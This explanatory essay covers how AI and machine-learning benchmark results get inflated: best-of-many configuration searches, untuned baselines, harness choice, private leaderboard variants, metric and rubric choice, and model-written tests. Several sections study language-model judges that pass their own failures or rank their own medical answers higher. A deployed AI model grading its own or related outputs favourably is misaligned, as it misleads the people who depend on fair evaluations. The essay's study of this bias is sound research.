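If noise is independent across configurations, an author who tried 294 configurations of one system and two configurations of its rival would expect the first system to lead by 7.5 points even if the two were equally good. More than half of the gain from 294 tries comes from the first ten, so even a modest search can produce a misleading lead.

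The last column is more realistic, because similar configurations of one system tend to get the same questions right. If the 200 questions happen to suit one configuration, they suit nearly all of them. This shared luck raises all the scores together, so the author can't benefit from it by picking the highest score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ of the variance is specific to each configuration, and the expected gain falls to s × √(1 − ρ) × c(m). At a correlation of 0.9, the gain is just under a third of what it would be with uncorrelated scores.

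The number of tries a search would need to produce a 5-point lead by chance depends heavily on the correlation. Ten would be enough if the noise were independent, but it would take about a million at a correlation of 0.9. Readers could estimate the correlation from the scores of rejected configurations, but authors rarely publish them.

Geometric SMOTE has a further advantage in such a search. Plain SMOTE places artificial examples on the line between two real ones. Geometric SMOTE places them in a region around that line, and one of its settings can shrink the region back to the line. A search that includes this setting can hardly do worse than SMOTE, and it does better whenever another setting scores higher by chance. The method may still have some merit, because the auditors also ran their own benchmark under common rules with two strong learning programs, a random forest and gradient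 boosting. Geometric SMOTE was the only variant to beat SMOTE at ranking cases, though only on one measure and with a tuned random forest.

A significance test does not fix the problem. Researchers ran one in 52 of the 71 studies, but a test on the data they used to pick the settings does not account for the other configurations they tried.

### Competitors that nobody tuned

Research on optimizers shows that poor tuning of the competitor can produce a larger error than luck. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a language model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard, and the inventors of newer optimizers often report that theirs train a model up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care and compared them again in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

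Many of the earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, and made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

For the full comparison, the team started each optimizer near its inventors' settings and changed one setting at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the model's error on held-out text by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of training text. For their largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

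They measured speed-up by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same error, so a speed-up of 1.4× means AdamW needs 40% more text.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | After equal tuning, up to 520 million parameters | At 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | Under 1.2× on average | Not tested |
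| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speed-up | Not tested |

Some of the progress is real, since a 1.3× speed-up reduces the training text needed by nearly a quarter. But no optimizer exceeded 1.4× in any of these tests, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage no longer carried over to other benchmarks. Across ten of them, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%.

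Soap's claim came closest to the retest result, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. We would expect this pattern if weak baselines had inflated the other claims.

Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW worked best at a much lower learning rate on this text than on fully shuffled text, so their careful tuning still produced a weak baseline. Three of the four researchers behind the retest (Hall, Ma and Liang) had helped invent Sophia, so they published a result against their own method.

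Giving every system the same settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, for example, is a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero. The optimizer AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, and the optimizer Lion with about 0.6. A researcher who runs both at 0.1 can truthfully report that they had the same settings, but Lion will do worse than it would at 0.6.

Careful teams can still disagree about which system is better. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while Semenov and colleagues, who published at about the same time, found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text that the model processes between adjustments. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens (word fragments), which suited their large array of chips. In their most thoroughly tuned experiments, Semenov and colleagues used batches of 100,000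 tokens or fewer, which suit a handful of chips and favour optimizers that smooth out noise. Each team's ranking may be right for people with similar hardware.

Authors can also leave out the competitor most likely to beat them. Only one of the 71 SMOTE studies compared its new method with giving the rare category more weight, and only three compared it with moving the decision threshold. Of the studies published before 2010, 86% included a run on the unaltered data, compared with 54% of those published since 2021. In the auditors' benchmark, a tuned threshold beat SMOTE by about 0.04 with both strong learning programs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy on the two categories. Many authors therefore claim a win over SMOTE without testing a simpler method that also beats it.

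Sometimes a competitor's score is taken from another paper. In the paper on a method called EMDO, six columns of results exactly match those in an earlier paper by another group on all nine data sets that the two share. EMDO's inventors say that they used the same data sets but not that they copied the results, so a reader would assume that they had run the methods in those columns themselves.

### One model in two test set-ups

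For AI agents, tuning includes the harness, also called the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The benchmark's operator also reports results with a "provider adapter", a harness adapted to one developer's models.

| Score on ARC-AGI-3, % | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
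|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9%. Faisal (2026) reports the newer model's 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both of that model's scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

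On the standard harness, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one. Changing the harness raised the older model's score by 37 points and the newer model's by 30. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the older model's standard run used the maximum reasoning effort, so too little reasoning is unlikely to explain its lower score.

The harness can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, nearly 9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A table that used OpenAI's adapted score and Anthropic's standard one would put GPT-6.2 Astra 21 points ahead without misreporting either score.

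The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because the same harness might do little for a weaker model. The standard score is not necessarily fairer, either. The same set-up may suit one system better than another, as with Lion and AdamW, and customers can use OpenAI's models with software made for those models. Comparing the models at their best would also require a harness adapted to Claude with similar care.

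### Private tries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A model with a 400-point lead over another has about a 91% chance of winning a vote between them, while a 17-point lead gives it a 52% chance.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and could publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4. The researchers identified the variants by asking each model who had made it, so a few attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators also had an interest in defending it.

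Singh and colleagues argue that this selection inflates scores, by about 50 points in a simulation with 20 variants. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the boost is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it fades as new votes come in.

The best-of-m calculation explains most of this disagreement. After n votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of 347/√n points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. If a company tests 50 identical variants, the best will score on average about 14 points (2.25 × 6.3) above the true value. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 because they use s√(2 ln m), an upper bound on the expected gain. If the variants are identical, the two sides are only a few points apart.

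But companies test variants because they expect them to differ. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of 50 should score about 47 points above the average variant. True differences account for 20²/21², or 91%, of both the variance in the observed scores and the winner's expected lead.

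| Spread of true scores among 50 variants | Best variant's expected lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

When the variants differ more, the winner's lead is larger and a smaller share of it is luck. The dispute is therefore largely about whether to count the rest of the lead as bias. The operators argue in *Feedback on Figure 7* that it isn't bias, writing that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is a good answer for someone choosing between models, provided the company releases the variant it tested.

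An Arena score is a poor guide to which company builds better models when companies test different numbers of variants. If variants' scores have a spread of 20 points, a company that tests 27 and publishes the best can expect a score 42 points higher than an equally good company that tests one. Arena replies that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic groups and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

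The size of the advantage depends on the true spread among variants, which neither side has measured. Arena is right that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points. A summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which would require a spread of 65. In a real test, two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, but their uncertainty ranges overlap, and a single pair is weak evidence of the usual spread.

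Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1069 and 1052. They presented this as evidence that repeated submissions give an advantage, and did so again in their slides for NeurIPS 2025. Arena calls the 17-point gap ordinary statistical noise. It is, but a company can exploit that noise by submitting a model twice and keeping the higher score. However, the uncertainty ranges of about 20 points on either side suggest that each copy had only about 1,000 votes, so luck affected the scores more than it would have with 3,000.

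The 14 points of luck disappear if Arena scores the model on new votes alone, but shrink only to about 8.6 if it adds 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 that the company used to pick its winner. The real part of the lead stays the same in both cases. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Even the real part of the gain may be worth less outside the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena prompts. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the first scored 66.5% and the second 65.9%. Arena objects that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model judge instead of human votes,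 so the gain in actual votes could be much smaller.

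## Checking the metric, the rubric and the grader

Even if Alder's engineer tunes Birch as carefully as her own program, she still decides what counts as a good answer. Giving half points for finding the right page helped Alder more than Birch, although neither program had changed. The rule was reasonable, but it rewarded something Alder happened to do well.

### A metric that rewards the method

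SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of a rare category to the training data, shows how large this effect can be. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* compared using SMOTE with training on the unaltered data. It tested 106 data sets with each of six learning algorithms and scored all 636 pairings on several metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Share of rare cases caught, multiplied by share of common cases left alone (then the square root) | 83.5% |
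| F1 | Balance between the share of rare cases caught and the share of alarms that are right | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | How often a random rare case scores higher than a random common one | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | Share of alarms that are right, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds | 34.3% |
| Brier score | Squared error of the predicted probabilities | 26% at most |

All five rows describe the same runs, so a supporter of SMOTE could publish only the first row, and a critic only the last two, without misreporting any numbers.

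The metrics give different results because SMOTE mostly shifts the threshold, the score above which a program assigns a case to the rare category. A program trained on balanced data treats rare cases as if they were common, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

In an invented set of 1,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for honest payments and on 2 for fraudulent ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A program that minimises errors on these data flags payments that score above 2.1. If it is trained on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, it flags those that score above 1, halfway between the two centres.

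| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 100 | 46 | 84 |
| Honest payments flagged, out of 900 | 16 | 143 |
| G-mean | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Every payment keeps its score, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. The G-mean rises because the program catches 38 more frauds, and the 127 extra false alarms lower it only slightly because they are just 14% of the honest payments. F1 falls because most alarms are now false. As the SMOTE auditors point out, the halfway point in this simple case is also the threshold with the highest possible G-mean. Balancing the data moves the program to that threshold, which anyone could have done by hand without artificial data.

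G-mean is a reasonable metric. On the breast X-ray data that motivated SMOTE, a program that labels every case healthy is 97.68% accurate, slightly better than a decision tree, so researchers needed a metric other than accuracy. A bank that loses more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm may also want a lower threshold. But it is a mistake to credit SMOTE with an improvement that changing the threshold alone would have produced.

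According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, the share of studies reporting G-mean rose from 29% before 2010 to 71% since 2021. Researchers most often justify their choice of metrics by saying that other people use them. None of the 71 studies measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, where SMOTE does worst. That omission matters in medicine, where independent studies found that rebalancing made models overstate patients' risks.

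This mechanism explains why SMOTE beats doing nothing, but not why researchers report that their newer methods beat SMOTE. Both SMOTE and the newer methods rebalance the data, and the newer methods won 307 of 369 decided comparisons on AUC, which ignores the threshold. (At least two papers use "AUC" for a measure that does depend on it.) The newer methods' advantage on AUC must come from something else, such as real progress or tuning on test data, which half of these studies did. Their lead is much smaller on precision, the share of alarms that are right, where they won 62 comparisons and SMOTE won 47.

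A reader can test a metric by working out what the simplest shortcut would score. Under the engineer's half-point rule, a program that finds every page but never reads a figure gets 5 out of 10. Cedar, the keyword search, gets the same score even though it is no use for reading invoices.

### A rubric that matches the training

No formula can score medical advice, so benchmark authors write rubrics for it. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria. Each has a weight, and an answer loses points if it meets a criterion with a negative weight.

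A company that writes a rubric has to decide what a good answer looks like. It may prefer answers that are brief, or that tell people to go to hospital sooner rather than later. The same preferences usually guide how the company trains its model. Developers also increasingly use rubrics in training, rewarding the model for each criterion it meets. A model trained this way will do well on its own company's rubric, even if every grade is correct and the model has never seen the test questions.

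Suppose two programs, Alder and Birch, both read an invoice correctly. Each program's makers write a rubric that gives two points for the right figure. Alder's makers add one point for putting the figure first and one for using fewer than 20 words, while Birch's add one for stating the currency and one for mentioning any discount. Alder gives only the figure, and Birch writes a short paragraph. Alder wins 4–2 under its makers' rubric and loses 2–4 under Birch's, although both programs get full points for the figure under both rubrics.

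Replacing the grader would not reveal this advantage, because any careful grader applying the same criteria would reach the same result. To reveal it, the two companies would have to exchange rubrics. The comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour documents came close to this, since each document works as a long list of criteria. Each model did better under its own company's document.

Whether the advantage is a problem depends on what the result is used to claim. Alder's rubric is the right one for customers who want a bare figure, but it is a mistake to present the 4–2 result as evidence that Alder reads invoices better. Readers can check for this problem by recalculating the scores with only the criteria that any expert would accept, such as the correct figure or dose, and not those that reflect a preference. They can do this only if the author publishes results for each criterion.

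### Judges that pass their own failures

Using a model as the judge adds the problem of self-preference, the model's tendency to grade its own or related models' outputs higher than they deserve. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether narrow yes-or-no criteria prevent it. Twelve models answered the same tasks and then graded all the answers, one criterion at a time.

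They looked at criteria that an answer fails and counted how often the judge passes it anyway. Their measure is a ratio:

self-preference = share of its own failures that a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1, so general leniency does not count as bias. The denominator excludes models related to the judge, such as another size of the same model, which have a separate ratio.

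Software can check the answers in two of the three benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with hidden tests. The judge has to decide from the code whether it will pass those tests. HealthBench has no such check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the correct verdict. The table gives the ratios for seven of the twelve judges.

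| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges have ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios are statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio is 1.47, with a wide interval of 0.48 to 2.53 because GPT-5 fails too few instructions for a precise estimate. The evidence is much stronger on code, where most judges show significant self-preference.

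GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because its denominator is tiny. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed other models' failures. If it passed 1% of their failures and 20% of its own, the ratio would be 20, but its overall score would rise far less than twentyfold.

GPT-5's failures might also be harder for any judge to spot than other models' failures. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the twelve judges graded them correctly. In the three groups with useful data, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. Failures that are hard for every judge therefore don't explain the ratio, but failures that are hard for GPT-5 in particular still could. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it grades the code. It would then pass its own error without favoring its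 own work, and the score would be just as wrong as if it had.

Some evidence suggests that recognition matters too. The researchers asked nine of the judges which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. Extra reasoning did not help. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate when it reasoned before grading, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

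Some judges grade their own answers more harshly than others'. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick passed its own failures only 0.71 times as often as unrelated models', and the ratio for its smaller relative was nearly the same, at 0.72. The two Claude judges also graded each other more harshly, with ratios of 0.91 and 0.89. But when Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's answers only with answers from models of similar quality, Claude Haiku's ratio for itself rose from 0.90 to 1.13, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 0.71. Haiku's low initial ratio may have come from comparing it with much better or worse models.

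For a leaderboard, the effect on scores matters more than the ratio. With each judge's general leniency accounted for, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 higher than the panel did on HealthBench, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 11 points higher. However, six other judges, four of them from other companies, also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points, probably because weak judges miss a weak model's failures. Self-preference in the strict sense may therefore account for only 6 to 8 of the 11 points.

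The two measures can even give opposite results. GPT-5 passed the failures of its relative GPT-oss-120B 1.37 times as often as those of unrelated models, yet the score it gave GPT-oss-120B was 1.5 points below the panel's, again after allowing for leniency. The ratio counts only failures that a judge wrongly passes, while the score also depends on successes that it wrongly fails and on each criterion's weight. Readers who find a self-preference ratio in a paper should therefore look for the change in score as well.

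Within HealthBench, self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on subjects such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker on whether the answer followed instructions. Companies' tastes are also most likely to differ in the areas where self-preference was stronger, so a company that writes the rubric and supplies the judge could gain from both on the same criteria.

### Eight models rank each other's medical answers

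With a rubric, the judge assesses one answer at a time. Many evaluations instead have the judge rank several answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one.

Their main measure compares judges on the same answer:

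answer rank bias = average place that the other seven judges give an answer − place that its own model gives it

If outsiders rank an answer fifth and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2 places. Writing excellent answers doesn't increase a model's measured bias, because outsiders rank those answers highly too. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than outsiders did, and all eight showed the bias. The places in the table are calculated from the biases and win rates that Ansari and colleagues published.

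| Model | Average place from outsiders | Average place from itself | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

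Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first nearly every time, but the other judges also ranked them best, so bias improved their average place by less than one. GPT-5.6 Sol's case is more serious because outside judges ranked its answers in the lower half of the table, while a study that used Sol as its only judge would report an average place of 1.7 for them. According to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks.

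The eight models ranked their own answers about one place too high on average. They gave themselves an average place of 3.4, but the places in any correct ranking of eight answers average 4.5. The physicians reviewing the answers have not finished, so Sol may be right and the outsiders wrong, but the eight models can't all be right about their own answers.

Averaging over all eight judges reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the combined ranking, Sol came fourth with an average place of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifth with 4.39. Leaving out each model's vote for itself puts Sonnet 5 ahead, because Sol's lead came entirely from its own vote.

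The judges had five criteria to consider, including accuracy, source quality and completeness. When the researchers removed the criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26 places. The rubric therefore neither caused the bias nor noticeably reduced it. But the criteria were broad, and the judges could rank the answers in a different order from their rubric scores, so the result is weak evidence about how a detailed checklist like HealthBench's would affect bias.

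Naming the author of each answer also changed little. On 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Hiding names is a sensible precaution, but a model can still rank answers higher when their style or kind of evidence resembles its own. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

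Rubric scores can hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale from 0 to 5, than outsiders did, but it ranked its own answer above 94% of its competitors' answers. It was evidently even stricter with everyone else. Checking only whether a judge inflates its own score would miss Terra's bias, which is the second largest in the table.

Longer answers also ranked higher. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, after controlling for which model wrote it. That is appropriate if completeness and length make advice better, but it gives an advantage to any company whose model writes long answers and whose rubric rewards completeness.

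### Tests that a model writes

A model can also write the test, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues on translation from languages such as Bemba. Gemini's average place was 1.22 when it both wrote and graded the test, compared with 1.51 when GPT-4.1 did both and 1.46 when Claude did. The bias is 1.22 minus the average of the other two, 1.48, which gives −0.26. A negative number means that the model does better on its own test. The next table drops the minus signs and shows how many places each model gained in each role, out of a possible two.

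| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, separate program grades | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grades translations of texts by people | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes the texts and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Claude gained 0.55 places from both writing and grading, more than the 0.40 its separate gains add up to. GPT-4.1 gained 0.29, less than it gained from grading alone, which doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' description of the two effects as compounding. The rows are only loosely comparable because the middle one uses different texts, but they suggest that grading is usually the larger source of bias.

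A model can gain from writing the test texts because it repeats itself in languages it knows poorly. In 22% of Gemini's texts, some phrase recurred at least ten times, and Gemini was somewhat better than its rivals at turning its own muddled texts into clean English. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most varied. Gemini's gain from writing the test was 0.24 places on the repetitive texts and 0.17 on the varied ones, while Claude's gain disappeared on the varied texts.

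A second route, unrelated to style, is the choice of questions. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with the text. This requirement led the models to produce texts that were easier to translate, and Gemini's error score for Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A model that has to supply an answer seems to avoid questions it cannot answer. Alder's engineer did much the same when she built a benchmark from invoices she had already taught Alder to read.

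Other model-written tests show little or no such advantage. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write almost 17,000 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's minds, and had a panel of models answer them. Software graded about 78% of the answers, and a model judge graded the rest using a rubric. Across the collection, the researchers describe the gap between a model family's scores on its own questions and on other families' questions as typically modest.

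Zheng and colleagues give exact figures for the English computer science questions, where eight families took part. The gaps range from 2.6 points in favour of GPT models to 9.1 points against Claude. They warn that a family may do badly on its own questions simply because it wrote hard ones, but their figures allow a rough correction. The middle column below shows how much better the whole panel did on each family's questions than on the other families' questions, using only those that software could score.

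| Family | Gap on its own questions, points | How much easier they were for the panel | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Qwen appeared to do worse on its own questions because they were difficult. Seven of the eight families now have an advantage or disadvantage of no more than about a point on their own questions. Only Claude still does noticeably worse on its own, and that result is based on 243 answers from a single model. The model judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Gemini models show no sign of having benefited from this.

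The same correction changes the interpretation of *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu's set of software-version questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.0% on the questions that Gemini had proposed and 83.9% on those from the Claude and GPT families, a significant deficit of 14 points. All five other models did slightly better on their own family's questions. If Gemini had written the hardest questions, that would explain both results, because those questions lower Gemini's home score and the other models' away scores. We can cancel the effect of difficulty by averaging the models within each family and applying the crossed calculation. The mean home score is then 79.6% and the mean away score 80.7%. The home advantage is about −1 point, though with 60 questions from each family it could easily be several points in either direction.

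### Why the results differ

This is probably largely because software can check an answer about version numbers but not the quality of a translation. But it also matters whether software or a model does the checking. On IFEval, most judges had self-preference ratios slightly above 1 even when they were checking objective criteria such as "no commas". A benchmark author who uses a model to judge checkable questions therefore loses most of the protection those questions offer against self-preference.

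Removing the judge doesn't always remove the advantage, either. In the translation experiment, models still gained from writing the texts when a separate program did the grading. Open-ended tasks leave room to exploit style in the question as well as the answer, while a question about whether version 2.1 satisfies a requirement leaves hardly any.

The studies also differ in language. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the bias almost disappeared when the models wrote their texts in English and then translated them into Bemba or Aymara. When the models wrote and graded general chatbot prompts in English, Gemini and Claude showed negligible bias, although GPT-4.1 still gained about 0.2 places. Those prompts were open-ended, so open-endedness alone does not produce a large effect. The two studies with checkable answers used English, Chinese and formal notation, in which all the models are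 fluent, and this may partly explain their reassuring result.

The medical answers were in English, however, and the judges strongly favoured their own. One likely reason is that these judges had to rank eight answers without ties, while the chatbot judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 6. A slight preference between two nearly equal answers disappears when both get a 5, but in a strict ranking it determines which one is placed higher. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they graded them one at a time.

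The instructions to the question writers may also have mattered. Chen and Liu asked for challenging questions and discarded the writers' answers, so a model could neither steer its questions towards what it could answer nor have its own mistakes counted as correct. Zheng and colleagues kept the writers' answers but removed questions that looked ambiguous or had a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues asked for variety in topic, length and style, which did not push the models to write questions that were difficult for them.

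## Benchmarks published by large AI companies

The companies that make the best-known language models also write many of the benchmarks that rank them. This section covers benchmarks that a maker of general-purpose language models has published since January 2025, if the launch paper reported scores for at least one of the company's own models and at least two from rivals. Fixing this rule in advance reduces the risk of picking only striking cases.

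In its launch paper for BrowseComp, a set of questions that take long web searches to answer, OpenAI scored only its own systems. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI tested only one outside model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first.

| Benchmark | Company | First at launch | Company's best model | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, 2025 | OpenAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2nd | An OpenAI model |
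| HealthBench, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 1st | An OpenAI model |
| SimpleQA Verified, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | A model judge |
| Gaia2, 2025 | Meta | GPT-5 | Near the bottom | Software and a model judge |
| GDPval, 2025 | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2nd | Human experts |
| FACTS Benchmark Suite, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | Model judges |
| HealthBench Professional, 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Clinicians | 1st | A model judge |

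The companies' own systems won four of the seven. These benchmarks are prominent rather than randomly sampled, so the share could be quite different among lesser-known ones. If four equally good developers competed on each benchmark, the author's system would win at least four of the seven about 7% of the time by chance. The result is weak evidence of an advantage, especially because a company may launch a benchmark at about the time it releases a strong new model.

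Companies' losses on their own benchmarks are more informative than their wins. Large AI companies have published benchmarks on which a competitor beat them, and Omer suspects that sellers of document software rarely do this. One example is OpenAI's PaperBench, which asks models to reproduce published AI research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%, even though an OpenAI model did the grading.

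However, that result depended on the harness. With a second harness that stopped models from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the new prompts suited its models better, and they kept Claude's 21.0% as the main result, though another company could have led with o1's 24.4%.

### GDPval, which OpenAI lost at launch

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how well models do paid office work, and its main result uses neither a formula nor a model judge. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and are the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work.

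Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished response, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used those for the main comparison.

Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the models' work with the human expert's, without being told which was which. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each of which took more than an hour on average.

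Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second, as TechRadar reported at the time in *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. A 95% interval around Claude's score would extend between 2 and 7 points either way, depending on how similar the nine comparisons on each task are.

Individual grades were noisy. Two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one of them called a tie. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts re-grade work on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, GPT-5's version won in 23% of the new ratings. Such noise pulls every model's score towards 50% but should not favour any one company.

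The graders may have been able to tell which model produced which file, because OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. But OpenAI ran the study, so any favouritism among the graders would probably have helped OpenAI's models, which makes recognisable style a poor explanation for Claude's win. It could matter more in a study won by the company that ran it.

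The models ran under different conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's app to include its new file-creation feature. They gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code and extra software libraries. The difference may have helped Claude, which did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs. GPT-5 led on plain text and made fewer mistakes in following instructions.

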